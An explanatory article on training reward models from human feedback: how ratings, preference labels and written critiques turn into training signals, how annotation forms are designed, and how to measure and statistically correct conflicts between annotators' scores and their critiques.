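# When human ratings and written critiques disagree: which should reward models learn from?

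## How ratings and critiques become training signals

A reward model estimates how favourably people would judge an AI system's output. Developers use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, on tasks that have no answer key, such as summarising an article or consoling a friend. People judge a sample of outputs, the reward model learns to predict those judgments, and developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

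Annotators give developers their judgments as scores or written critiques. A score can be a rating, which is a number given to a single response on a fixed scale such as 1 to 5, or a preference label, which is a choice between two responses, sometimes with a strength attached ("slightly better", "much better"). A critique explains what is good or bad in a response, or why one response is better than another. Some annotation projects collect both a score and a critique from the same person. When the two disagree, whoever trains the reward model has to decide what the annotator really thought.

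### From human judgments to a trained model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) set out steps that later projects still broadly follow. The goal was a model that writes short summaries of Reddit posts. For each post, the researchers sampled summaries from several sources, including the current model, its starting version and the post's own author. Labellers picked the better of two summaries, producing 64,832 comparisons. The researchers then trained a reward model on these choices. They took a language model that could already summarise and added a final layer that outputs one number for each pair of post and summary. Finally, the summariser, known as the policy, wrote new summaries, the reward model scored them, and training shifted the policy toward text that scored higher.

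That last step needs a brake. A reward model is dependable only on text that resembles what it learned from, and a policy that chases the number hard enough will drift away from such text. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the post, $y$ is the summary and $r$ is the reward model's score. The fraction compares the probability that the policy now gives to the summary with the probability it gave before this training began, and $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for moving away from that earlier probability. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained this way to those written by the Reddit posters 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human-written summaries.

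The labels behind this result were noisy. Labellers agreed with one another on 72% of the comparisons in the training set, and most comparisons had only one labeller. Labellers could also explain their decisions on the labelling website, but the reward model's loss used only their choices.

Information can get lost that way. Suppose an annotator reads a news article about two companies and rates a summary of it 4 out of 5. She writes: "Clear and well organised, but it gives the wrong year for the merger and leaves out the job losses." Other people, who see only her critique, give the summary a 2. This is the implied score, which a reader or a model infers from the critique alone.

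### The two standard losses

A loss is a number that measures how far a model's output lies from the label, and training adjusts the model to make it smaller. For ratings the usual choice is squared error:

$$L = (\hat{r} - y)^2$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the model's prediction and $y$ the human rating. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, trained reward models this way on ratings from 0 to 4 for five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

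Suppose a reward model predicts 3 for the merger summary. Training on the annotator's rating of 4 gives a loss of 1 and pushes the prediction up, while training on the implied score of 2 gives the same loss and pushes the prediction down just as hard. If a developer includes both numbers as labels for the summary, the total loss is smallest when the model predicts 3, which matches neither label.

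Preference labels call for a different loss, because there is no target number to hit. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns the gap between two rewards into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. Suppose a second summary of the same article is clumsily written but includes the right year and the job losses. If the reward model gives the first summary 2 and the second 1, the gap is 1 and the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator prefers the first and 1.31 if the annotator prefers the second. With a gap of 3, these losses become 0.05 and 3.05, so a wrong prediction produces a much larger loss when the model is more confident.

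This formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing, even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt. Wang and colleagues point out in *HelpSteer2* that a response with a Bradley-Terry reward of 4 on one prompt therefore need not be better than a response with a reward of 2 on another. Rewards from a model trained on ratings can be compared across prompts because the ratings use a fixed scale.

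The plain Bradley-Terry loss also ignores how strong a preference was. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) multiplied the loss by the strength, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better", so that misranking two very unequal responses counts three times as much as misranking near equals. They then compared the losses on the same prompts and responses, with ratings and preference labels collected separately for each purpose. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher reward, the strength-weighted Bradley-Terry model nearly matched the best squared-error model, at 92.7% against 93.0%, while the plain Bradley-Terry model reached 91.5%.

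Ratings and preference labels are less interchangeable than those results suggest. When two responses had received the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. This comparison did not involve critiques. The likely reason for the difference is that a five-point scale is coarse, so two responses can both deserve a 3 even when one is nicer to read.

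### Scalar and generative reward models

All the reward models described so far are scalar: each reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. A generative reward model writes text, as a chatbot does, giving first a critique and then a verdict, which may be a rating or a choice between two responses. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, also describes semi-scalar models, which have one output for the number and another for the text. Training a policy usually still requires a number, so the developer either reads it off the verdict or, as in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), uses the model's confidence in its verdict.

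Generative reward models, which write before judging, seem to judge slightly better than scalar ones but need far more computation. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds on the same human preference data in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Their best scalar models picked the better response 82.4% of the time on the RM-Bench benchmark and 73.7% on JudgeBench, compared with 84.2% and 75.1% for the best generative models. Some of that difference may come from the base models, because the generative models started from one already trained to reason at length. The team had first tried the scalar models' base, without success. A single generative judgment also took more than a hundred times as much computation, which a gain of one or two points may not justify for a policy that needs a reward on every practice answer.

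A generative reward model writes its own critiques, and training it requires no human ones. It is commonly trained by reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. The model writes several critiques with verdicts for the same pair of responses, and training makes the critiques whose verdict matches the human preference label more likely. With only two possible verdicts, a random guess is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The model calls both factually correct and picks the first for its better structure. The human annotator also picked the first, but because the second contains historical errors. An outcome reward gives the model's judgment full reward because its verdict matches the annotator's.

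One remedy is to add a process reward for giving the same reasons that people gave. This reward is often gated, so the model receives it only when its verdict is right. The method needs human critiques, which are scarce. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a training set built on the assumption that they will stay scarce. In that set, 12,000 examples had a human critique and the other 48,000 had only a preference label.

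### What a score carries and what a critique carries

Wang and colleagues, in the same 2026 paper, offer a simple way to think about what a score contains. Let $z_1, \dots, z_K$ stand for how well a response does on each quality that matters, such as accuracy or clarity, and let $w_1, \dots, w_K$ stand for how much each quality counts in this particular case. The overall judgment is then roughly the weighted sum

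$$w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_K z_K$$

and the score is all that the annotator hands over. The weighing has happened, which is the hard part, but nobody else can see how it went.

The annotator might score the merger summary 5 for clarity, 5 for organisation, 2 for accuracy and 2 for coverage. If clarity and organisation each carry a third of the weight, and accuracy and coverage a sixth each, the overall rating is 4. A reader who gives no credit for good prose when a summary has wrong and missing facts would get 2 from the same four scores. The critique is consistent with either rating. A rating of 4 could also describe a quite different summary, one that is accurate and complete but a bit muddled, scoring 5 for accuracy and coverage and 3 for clarity and organisation, with equal weights.

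Written guidelines only partly limit this freedom. Stiennon and colleagues also had labellers rate summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Under their rubric, a summary that contradicts the original post in any way can score at most 5 for accuracy, and a summary missing one important piece of information scores about 4 for coverage. The rubric has no such rule for overall quality. Their instructions for comparing two summaries list six qualities in rough order of importance, with the caveat that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions".

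With enough ratings, a developer can estimate from the scores alone how much annotators weighed each quality. In *HelpSteer2*, helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with correctness ratings but only 0.06 with verbosity ratings, so those annotators evidently cared about errors and hardly at all about length. But these figures are averages over thousands of responses, and they don't show what one annotator was weighing when she gave a summary a 4. A reward model trained on scores has only those scores to learn from. If the preferred responses in a dataset happen to be more detailed, the model may reward detail even where it is padding.

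A critique supplies much of what the score lacks. It identifies the qualities the annotator considered and often where the fault lies, so a second person can open the article and check the year of the merger. But it usually leaves out how serious the fault is. "But it gives the wrong year" could describe a minor error or a disqualifying one. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that 7.6% of its annotators' written justifications did not indicate which response was better. Some listed strengths and weaknesses without comparing them, and others called the two responses equal, although annotators could not choose a tie. Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* had only one or two sentences, 10 to 50 words, to justify a choice between responses that averaged about 1,700 characters each.

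### Three kinds of conflict

The idea of turning text into scores predates today's chatbots. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda from the AI company DeepMind, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed first learning what users want from their feedback, then training the agent on the result. They observed that people are generally poor at training an agent by giving it numerical rewards directly. They suggested, among other remedies, learning to translate natural-language remarks into the rigid format that a reward model's dataset requires, which would let users give feedback much more efficiently. An implied score is such a translation. If the annotator has also given a score, a developer can compare the two. The critique and the given score conflict when the critique, read alone, supports a clearly different score. Conflicts come in three kinds, and the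 weighted sum helps to distinguish them.

In a contradiction, the written critique supports the response that the annotator rated lower. For example, an annotator marks the first merger summary as better but writes, "The second one gets the year right and mentions the layoffs. The first would mislead a reader." No choice of weights can reconcile the label with the critique, because they indicate that different responses are better.

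In a severity mismatch, the rating and the critique point in the same direction but differ in strength. For example, an annotator might mark one response as "much better" but mention only that its headings are a little tidier. The guidelines for *HelpSteer2-Preference* reserve "slightly better" for minor differences in clarity and formatting, so a reader who knows them will infer the weaker label. The record with the 4 and the 2 fits most naturally here too, because the annotator and her readers agree on the merits and the faults but differ on how much the faults should lower the score.

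Silence means that the critique omits what drove the score. For example, an annotator gives a summary 2 out of 5 because it is three times the requested length, but writes only "Accurate and easy to follow." The comment is true, but readers will guess a score of 4 or 5 because it leaves out one of the qualities in the sum.

When a critique omits a reason for the rating, the omission is easy to mistake for a mismatch of severity. The annotator may have given the merger summary a 4 because it explained a complicated deal more clearly than the article did, but never written that down. Her record looks the same either way, so a developer can find out which happened only by asking her or having someone else read the article and the summary.

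## Collecting a rating and a critique from the same person

Developers can most easily ask an annotator why she gave a faulty summary a 4 while she still has it in front of her. What they learn depends on which questions the annotation form contains, what order they come in, and what happens when two of her answers conflict. Experiments have tested some of these choices, while others are based on little more than the habits of people who build datasets.

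### Two forms in use

For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues collected 40,476 comparisons between pairs of responses. Annotators rated each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness, ticked boxes for particular faults such as missing information, and then chose the better response. They explained each helpfulness rating in 50 to 250 words, without mentioning the other response, and justified their choice in one or two sentences. They could look up facts with a search engine but could not use AI tools.

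The guidelines required these answers to be consistent. An annotator could mark a response "slightly better" only if its helpfulness rating was at most one point higher, and "much better" only if the gap was at least two. The justification had to open by restating the label, as in "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2". This keeps the text uniform, but a developer looking for conflicts between ratings and critiques has to delete that sentence first, because a model that infers a score from the critique could otherwise copy it from there.

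Three to five people judged each pair, and annotators for the specialist subsets needed a relevant degree, work experience as a software engineer or fluency in the language. Wang and colleagues discarded every pair that anyone had marked "neither response is valid". For each remaining pair, they kept the three labels closest to one another, on a scale from −3 to 3, and discarded the pair if those three differed by more than 2. Suppose five annotators give a pair 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3. The filter removes the labels from the two who preferred the other response, and the average of the remaining three rounds to 2. The surviving labels agree very well, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, but this was measured after the filter had removed the dissenters. The filter also doesn't use the written reasons, so a justification that contradicts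 its label can remain in the data.

In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked annotators the narrower question of whether a message written by an AI agent gives away private information. In one scenario, an aid worker wants to email a logistics officer a list of households that need extra rations, with family sizes and registration numbers. One draft contains only that information, while the other adds the children's malnutrition measurements. Annotators marked whether each draft leaked anything sensitive or left out anything relevant, rated which draft was better and how clearly on a five-point scale, and explained their choice. The final dataset has 3,516 annotations of 1,350 pairs, from 599 people.

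Once an annotator had submitted all this, the page showed her an AI-written comparison of what each draft contained, and she could revise any of her answers. Tamber and colleagues made her commit first so that the AI's text would not anchor her judgment. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) offers some evidence for this precaution, reporting that people changed their ratings of an answer's plausibility after reading a language model's arguments about it. The comparison in PrivacyAlign was milder because it listed information without judging whether any of it was private, but even a list of differences can affect what an annotator notices.

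### One overall score or several aspects

People who build datasets often expect annotators to judge more carefully if they have to work through their reasons. Quan (2024) tested this on humans in *DMoERM*, borrowing the idea from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. He randomly split 200 pairs of responses to creative and other writing requests into two groups. For one group, three annotators ranked the two responses in each pair. For the other, annotators first judged five aspects (fit to the request, expressiveness, readability, richness of content and logic) and then gave an overall preference. Judging the aspects first raised agreement on the overall preference by about 5 percentage points and slowed annotators by only about 10%, because they spent most of their time reading. Agreement on the separate aspects was also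 higher than agreement on the direct rankings.

In a study of this size, chance could easily have produced a five-point gap. If the groups were equal in size and annotators agreed about 70% of the time, the difference between the two agreement rates would have a standard error of nearly five points. Higher agreement also doesn't necessarily mean better labels. Annotators who use the same checklist will tend to agree more, even if the checklist leaves out something that readers care about.

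A better reason to collect aspect ratings is that they help explain an odd overall score. If the annotator of the merger summary rates it low on accuracy and coverage but gives it a 4 overall, the developer knows that she noticed the errors and gave them little weight. If she rates every aspect 2 and still gives a 4 overall, she must be rewarding some quality that the form doesn't list. Her critique alone would not separate these cases. The extra ratings slow annotation by 10%, but they are worth having whether or not they raise agreement.

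### Whether giving reasons changes the score

Psychologists have found that thinking about reasons can make judgments worse. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students judge brands of strawberry jam and compared their preferences with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who did not. In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups made choices further from expert opinion than a control group.

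Wilson and Schooler proposed a different explanation for each group. Looking for reasons can draw people's attention to poor criteria, which they then use to choose. Evaluating many attributes makes the options look more alike. The second effect could also occur with forms like Quan's. Annotators who have just judged five aspects may call a response "slightly better" when their first impression was "much better", and a reward model that weights pairs by strength of preference would learn less from that pair.

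Later experiments by other psychologists also found that deliberation reduced agreement with experts. But Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) point out that a changed attitude may be better informed. They still argue that the change can do harm, and they found that people who had thought about their reasons were less satisfied with their choices.

It's unclear how far this carries over to annotation. An annotator who has to say what is wrong with a news summary may check the article and find that the summary has the wrong year, but nobody can look up whether a jam tastes good. Asking for reasons therefore probably improves judgments of accuracy and is riskier for humour, tone or style. Expert opinion is also a questionable standard for a reward model meant to predict what ordinary users like. Quan's comparison comes from AI annotation, but it tested aspect judgments rather than written reasons.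 A developer can test whether asking for reasons helps on a particular task by running a pilot in which a random half of the annotators give reasons, then checking which half's scores are closer to a careful adjudication.

Until then, asking for the score first is the safer default, because the search for reasons will have influenced it less. It may still have some influence, since annotators who know they will have to explain themselves may start looking for reasons before they score. The critique may also become a defence of the score, and experiments on choice blindness show that people will defend even choices they never made. Putting the critique first would probably produce fewer conflicts, but that is a weak argument for it, because if the annotator adjusts her score to fit what she has just written, the two will agree even when the critique leaves out much of what she thought.

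### How much to write, and in what form

Annotators leave things out when they have to be brief. *HelpSteer3-Preference* limited justifications to one or two sentences, and they averaged 215 characters. The earlier *HelpSteer2-Preference*, also by Wang and colleagues, had no such limit, and its justifications averaged four sentences, or about 500 characters. Words about correctness appeared in 49% of the short justifications and 68% of the long ones, and words about length or detail in 31% and 47%. The prompts and annotators also differed, and a longer text is more likely to contain any given word, so the limit may not explain the whole drop. Still, when a critique doesn't account for the score, the length limit may be the only reason.

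A minimum length deals with the opposite problem. Tamber and colleagues required at least 12 words of explanation, plus at least 6 more for every box an annotator ticked, to say what the draft had leaked or missed. They added these minimums while testing the form in small pilots, but they give no figures on their effect. A 12-word explanation can easily be empty ("I prefer this one because it is better and more appropriate overall"). The six-word rule is probably more useful, because the annotator has to describe one fault in one response, which is hard to do without naming something.

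Those short descriptions come close to atomic reasons, the separate, checkable points that a developer would otherwise have to extract from a longer critique. In the rations scenario, one annotator ticked the leak box for the second draft and named the measurements and diagnoses it had exposed, which anyone can check against the draft. The guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference instead called for complete sentences and discouraged lists. Lists are easier to check, but free text lets an annotator say how her points relate, for example that one good explanation made up for two small mistakes. A sensible form would collect the list first and then one or two sentences on what decided the score. It could also ask how much each fault mattered, from "trivial" to "decisive", since critiques tend to omit severity.

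No feedback format can make up for information that annotators don't have. In PrivacyAlign, annotators saw the two drafts but not the agent's full record of emails and files, so they noticed omissions from one draft mostly when the other draft included the missing information.

### Ties and doubts

HelpSteer3-Preference, like its predecessor, gave annotators no tie option. Under its guidelines, annotators who considered two responses equal had to mark the shorter one as slightly better. The resulting label favors brevity without reflecting the annotator's own preference, and an honest critique from her would not support it. Wang and colleagues excluded pairs whose averaged label was zero from reward-model training, but this catches a tie only when annotators' forced choices happen to cancel out.

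PrivacyAlign offered annotators both "tie" and "unsure". The two are worth separating because "tie" means the annotator judged the responses equally good, while "unsure" means they couldn't tell. Tamber and colleagues checked each "unsure" annotation by hand and then dropped it. That keeps guesses out of the training labels, but it also removes some of the hardest cases. Someone studying conflicts between ratings and critiques would do better to keep these annotations in a separate file, since an annotator who can describe both responses but can't choose between them has still written a usable critique.

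### How many people should judge each item

With one annotator per item, a developer cannot tell whether an unusual annotation is due to the response or the annotator. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examined datasets in which the same four people labelled each item and explained every label. The annotators differed consistently, both in how often they used each label and in how they wrote their explanations. An annotator who writes only about faults will write harsh critiques even of responses she rates generously, and these conflicts are due more to her writing habits than to the responses. To detect such habits, a developer needs several annotators per item, an identifier for each annotator and enough items from each. PrivacyAlign limited each annotator to six items, which brought in more points of view but provided too little data to learn any one person's habits.

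The company that manages the annotators may also affect the ratings. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one vendor's labels clustered around "better", while labels from the vendor that handled the multilingual prompts clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first vendor may have trained its annotators to judge more strongly, although easier multilingual prompts could also explain the difference.

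Agreement figures can mislead when an answer is rare. Kappa corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Pairs of PrivacyAlign annotators agreed 75.8% of the time on whether a draft left out something relevant. But they marked an omission in only 16.5% of drafts, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree 72.4% of the time ($0.165^2 + 0.835^2$), so kappa is just 0.12. For preferences, a similar agreement rate of 78.1% gives a kappa of 0.61. Pooling several opinions seems to help with judging omissions. Tamber and colleagues carefully labelled 60 drafts themselves, and the annotators' majority label on omissions matched theirs with a kappa of 0.39. The researchers collected at least two annotations for each training pair and three for each test pair, then added more if there was no clear majority.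 This spends money where people disagree, which seems better than collecting a fixed number for every item.

### Warnings and first answers

A form can also check an annotator's answers for consistency before she saves them. Tamber and colleagues programmed theirs to warn annotators who preferred the only draft they had marked as leaking, chose a tie after giving the two drafts different marks, or tried to save in under 90 seconds. Annotators could dismiss the warnings. The checks used only the labels and the time spent, but a developer could easily have a language model read the explanation too and warn the annotator whenever the critique seems to imply a different score.

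Suppose the annotator of the merger summary gets such a warning and cannot save until her answers match. She can lower her 4 to a 2, delete the remark about the wrong year, or add some praise to justify the 4. Each change makes her answers consistent, but nobody can tell afterwards which one she made. If she had a good reason for the 4 that she didn't write down, lowering it replaces a correct rating with a wrong one. HelpSteer3-Preference requires preferences to follow the gap in helpfulness ratings, and this rule carries the same risk because an annotator can fix a mismatch by changing either the preference or the ratings.

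A developer can fix this by saving an annotator's first score and critique before any warning appears, letting her ignore the warning, and storing any revision as a second version with a line on why she changed it. The developer can then count how often annotators corrected the score, how often they corrected the text, and how many changed their minds after reading an AI-written comparison. Tamber and colleagues don't say whether they kept the first answers.

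Tamber and colleagues checked the explanations afterwards with a language model, Qwen3.6-27B, which processed every annotation and rated how specific the explanation was. It also reported which draft the explanation argued for, with a confidence level and a supporting quotation, and listed any statements that contradicted the ticked boxes or described something that was not in the drafts. The researchers reviewed annotators with many flagged explanations and removed all the work of those they confirmed had produced low-quality annotations. This process comes close to detecting conflicts between explanations and choices, but the model was given the annotator's choice, so it may have interpreted ambiguous explanations as supporting that choice. The researchers do not report what share of the explanations argued for the other draft.

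## Measuring how often the rating and the critique disagree

To count conflicts, a developer has to hide the annotator's score from readers, have them infer a score from the critique alone, and compare the two scores. People then check a sample of the results. Tamber and colleagues did not hide the score when they had a model check PrivacyAlign's explanations. A mistake at any step can create false conflicts or hide real ones.

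### Inferring a score from the critique

The critique may repeat the score, as the justifications in HelpSteer3-Preference do in their opening words, so hiding the score means removing it from the critique too. The developer also has to pair each critique with the score the annotator gave when writing it. In peer review, for example, conference reviewers can change their scores after reading the authors' reply but leave their reviews as they were. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (Lu, 2026) found that 29.7% of overall scores changed at this stage in 3,006 reviews for EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. Some other conferences publish only the final score, so a reviewer who changed the score but not the review can appear to have contradicted herself.

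Readers should see the rating scale and the annotators' guidelines but not the response, or they will start judging it themselves. They also need a "can't tell" option, because a forced guess from an uninformative critique can't show whether the critique conflicts with the rating. In a pilot, at least two people should read each critique, because the gap between their guesses shows how much disagreement comes only from interpreting the critique differently.

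A language model can read a whole dataset cheaply, but developers should test it against a very simple baseline. Lu asked four open models to infer reviewers' original scores from the text of their reviews. The guesses fell within half a point of the original score between 64% and 79% of the time. A program that ignores the review and always guesses the most common score is that close 71% of the time. One model did worse than this program, and only one of the four had a smaller root mean squared error, a measure that penalises large misses. Some of the misses may be correct readings of reviews that imply a different score from the one their author gave, but only a person who reads the review can tell these from misreadings.

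*Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) contains a simpler test, in which a model reads the rating and the review together. The model awards one point if the review's tone matches the rating and another if its reasons support the rating. This test avoids the guessing but has the same weakness as PrivacyAlign's check.

The developer must also decide how large a gap counts as a conflict, preferably before seeing the results. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score a set of translations that included duplicates from 0 to 100. In their main study, one person's two scores for the same translation differed by 8 to 14 points on average, depending on how many translations were on the screen. Two people's scores differed by 17 to 20 points. On a scale of 1 to 5, each step covers 25 points,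 so a difference of 20 is most of a step. A one-step gap between the given and the implied score is therefore ordinary, and two steps is a safer threshold. The merger summary, with a rating of 4 and an implied score of 2, just meets that threshold. For preference labels, the clearest sign of conflict is a critique that favours the other response.

People who check the sample should not see the model's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form showed the verdict, which pulls people's labels toward it. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) measured a similar effect by planting false error marks in translations and asking raters to revise the marks. The median rater left 8.8% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 13.5% in English-to-German ones, but one rater left 78.8%.

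Two people should check each sampled record independently, and the developer should report Cohen's kappa, which *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback, lists among the usual measures of agreement. As with omissions in PrivacyAlign, raw agreement will look high even if people check badly, because most records contain no conflict. If each person marks 10% of records as conflicts and they agree on 88%, kappa is only 0.33. This low figure is fair because both people flagged the same 4% of records, but each flagged another 6% that the other had passed. A program that always guesses the most common score has a kappa of zero, however common that score is, because its guesses match exactly only as often as chance predicts.

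### Correcting the count for the detector's mistakes

Suppose a model flags 12% of 1,000 records as conflicts. Human checks show that it catches 80% of the true conflicts, which is its sensitivity, and clears 95% of the other records, which is its specificity. The flagged share $p$ contains both correct flags and false alarms. If $\theta$ is the true conflict rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity, then

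$$p = s\,\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1} = \frac{0.12 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} \approx 0.093$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it when language models judge other models' work, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation.

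At the true rate of 9.3%, about 93 of the 1,000 records contain conflicts. The model flags 75 of these and 45 of the 907 records without conflicts, so about 62% of its 120 flags are correct. A developer who deleted every flagged record would lose 45 records without conflicts and still keep about 18 with them.

False alarms matter so much here because conflicts are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about harmful posts. In the example, raising the sensitivity from 80% to 90% would only increase the share of flags that are correct from 62% to 65%. Raising the specificity from 95% to 98% would increase it to about 80%.

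The correction's accuracy depends on the human labels used to estimate sensitivity and specificity. If the 95% came from 100 records without conflicts, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 99%, and the corrected conflict rate would then range from about 4% to 14%. With very few labels, the formula can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* applied it to a film catalogue with only three labels for estimating specificity, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1, because the denominator is then close to zero.

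*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles this uncertainty well. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The study then recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times, redrawing both the papers and the model's error rates each time, to get a confidence interval. This method still assumes that the model made mistakes at the same rate across all 65,704 pairs. That assumption could easily fail for a model that detects conflicts between ratings and critiques. For instance, it might read blunt critiques of code more accurately than polite critiques of poems.

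To estimate both error rates, people have to check unflagged records too. Checking only the flagged records would reveal the 45 false alarms but none of the missed conflicts. Missed conflicts make up only about 2% of the unflagged records, so a random sample of 200 would contain about four. A developer should therefore devote much of the checking to unflagged records.

### Ratings against rankings

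Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) reported in *Peering Through Preferences* that human ratings of AI responses disagree with rankings (their term for preference labels) about 60% of the time. Ratings and rankings are both scores, so this figure doesn't measure how often a score disagrees with a critique.

Bansal and colleagues collected ratings and pairwise preferences separately. Thirteen crowd workers rated single responses from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared pairs of responses, picking the better one or marking them "equal". Four people judged each item, and the main comparison combined the answers of three. To compare the formats, the researchers converted the ratings into preferences, so that a 5 and a 4 became a preference for the response rated 5, and two 5s became a tie. They also had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo do both tasks on a much larger set. It judged each pair in both orders,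 and a choice that changed with the order counted as a tie.

A tie in one format and a preference in the other counted as a full disagreement. Most of the disagreements were of this sort:

| Ratings compared with rankings | Humans (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% | 8.9% |
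| Total disagreement | 59.4% | 58.0% |

The paper's introduction swaps the two totals. Kappa, calculated from the paper's full tables, is about 0.11 for the humans and 0.06 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-3.5-Turbo has higher raw agreement but lower kappa because it rated so many pairs equal that more of its matches could be due to chance.

Ordinary disagreement between people could account for much of the human figure. Bansal and colleagues found that a fourth person's rankings agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. They gave half credit when only one side was a tie. Scored the same way, the human ratings and rankings in the table agree 63.1% of the time, so changing the format seems to have caused about as much disagreement as changing the person. The comparison is rough. Combined judgments from several people should agree more often than one person's do, so the format probably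 had some effect too.

Bansal and colleagues traced the disagreements partly to pairs close in quality. The ratings of the two responses differed by 1.58 points on average when both formats favoured the same response, and by 1.28 when they favoured opposite ones. They also asked new annotators to explain their judgments on 50 instructions. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling, with strict rules on wording and length. Most of the annotators who saw both responses preferred the second, and one of them called the first "kind of boring in comparison". Those who rated responses singly checked them against the rules and gave the first a 4 and the second a 2. Annotators seem to have focused on how engaging the responses were when comparing them, and on the rules when rating them singly. This explanation is plausible but rests on a handful of examples.

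The difference carried over into reward models. Bansal and colleagues trained one on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. They compared Alpaca's responses, with and without this selection, to those of an older OpenAI model on 553 new instructions. When people judged pairs, Alpaca's unselected responses won 33.9% of the time, compared with 39.2% for the ratings-trained model's picks and 45.1% for the rankings-trained model's. When people rated each response separately, the rankings-trained model had no advantage. Its picks improved on unselected responses by 4.3 points, and the ratings-trained model's picks improved on them by 5.0.

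The pattern remained when Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into preferences and trained both reward models with the same loss, which suggests that the different losses used earlier did not cause it. With GPT-3.5-Turbo now as the judge, the ratings-trained model won 46% of comparisons based on ratings, against 42% for the other model, but lost by 45% to 47.3% when the judge compared pairs. A developer who collects feedback and tests models in the same format is therefore likely to get too favourable a result.

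### Error marks and scores in machine translation

Translation researchers often ask people to mark every error in a text and say how serious it is. These marks work like a short critique that lists only faults. A standard scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) converts them into a score, with a penalty of 5 points for most major errors and 1 for most minor ones. Researchers can therefore calculate the score the marks imply instead of guessing it.

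In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in the output of systems from a 2020 translation competition, which had already ranked the systems by plain scores. For Chinese to English, where crowd workers had given the scores, the two rankings were negatively correlated. Ranked by marked errors, the crowd's second-place system came ninth of ten, and a human translation the crowd had placed last came second. For English to German, where researchers and translators had given the scores, a heavily reworded human translation rose from last to third. Freitag and colleagues suspect that inexperienced raters prefer literal translations.

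The professionals differed from the crowd in expertise as well as method. To separate the two, Freitag and colleagues had another group of professionals give plain scores from 0 to 6, without marking errors. Their rankings of the systems mostly matched the error-based ones, so much of the reordering came from who judged. But on single passages, the professionals' scores and error marks correlated at only about 0.5. Agreement on single passages matters more for reward models, because they learn from individual items rather than averages over thousands. Different people did the scoring and the marking, though, so some of the gap reflects differences of opinion between them.

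Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, removed that difficulty by having the same person mark the errors and then score the translation from 0 to 100. They compared the marks and the scores with error marks from an independent group of experts. The annotators' scores matched the experts' marks slightly better than the annotators' own marks did, with correlations of 0.23 against 0.17 in one group and 0.25 against 0.24 in another. These correlations are all low, but they suggest that the scores contained something the annotators hadn't marked.

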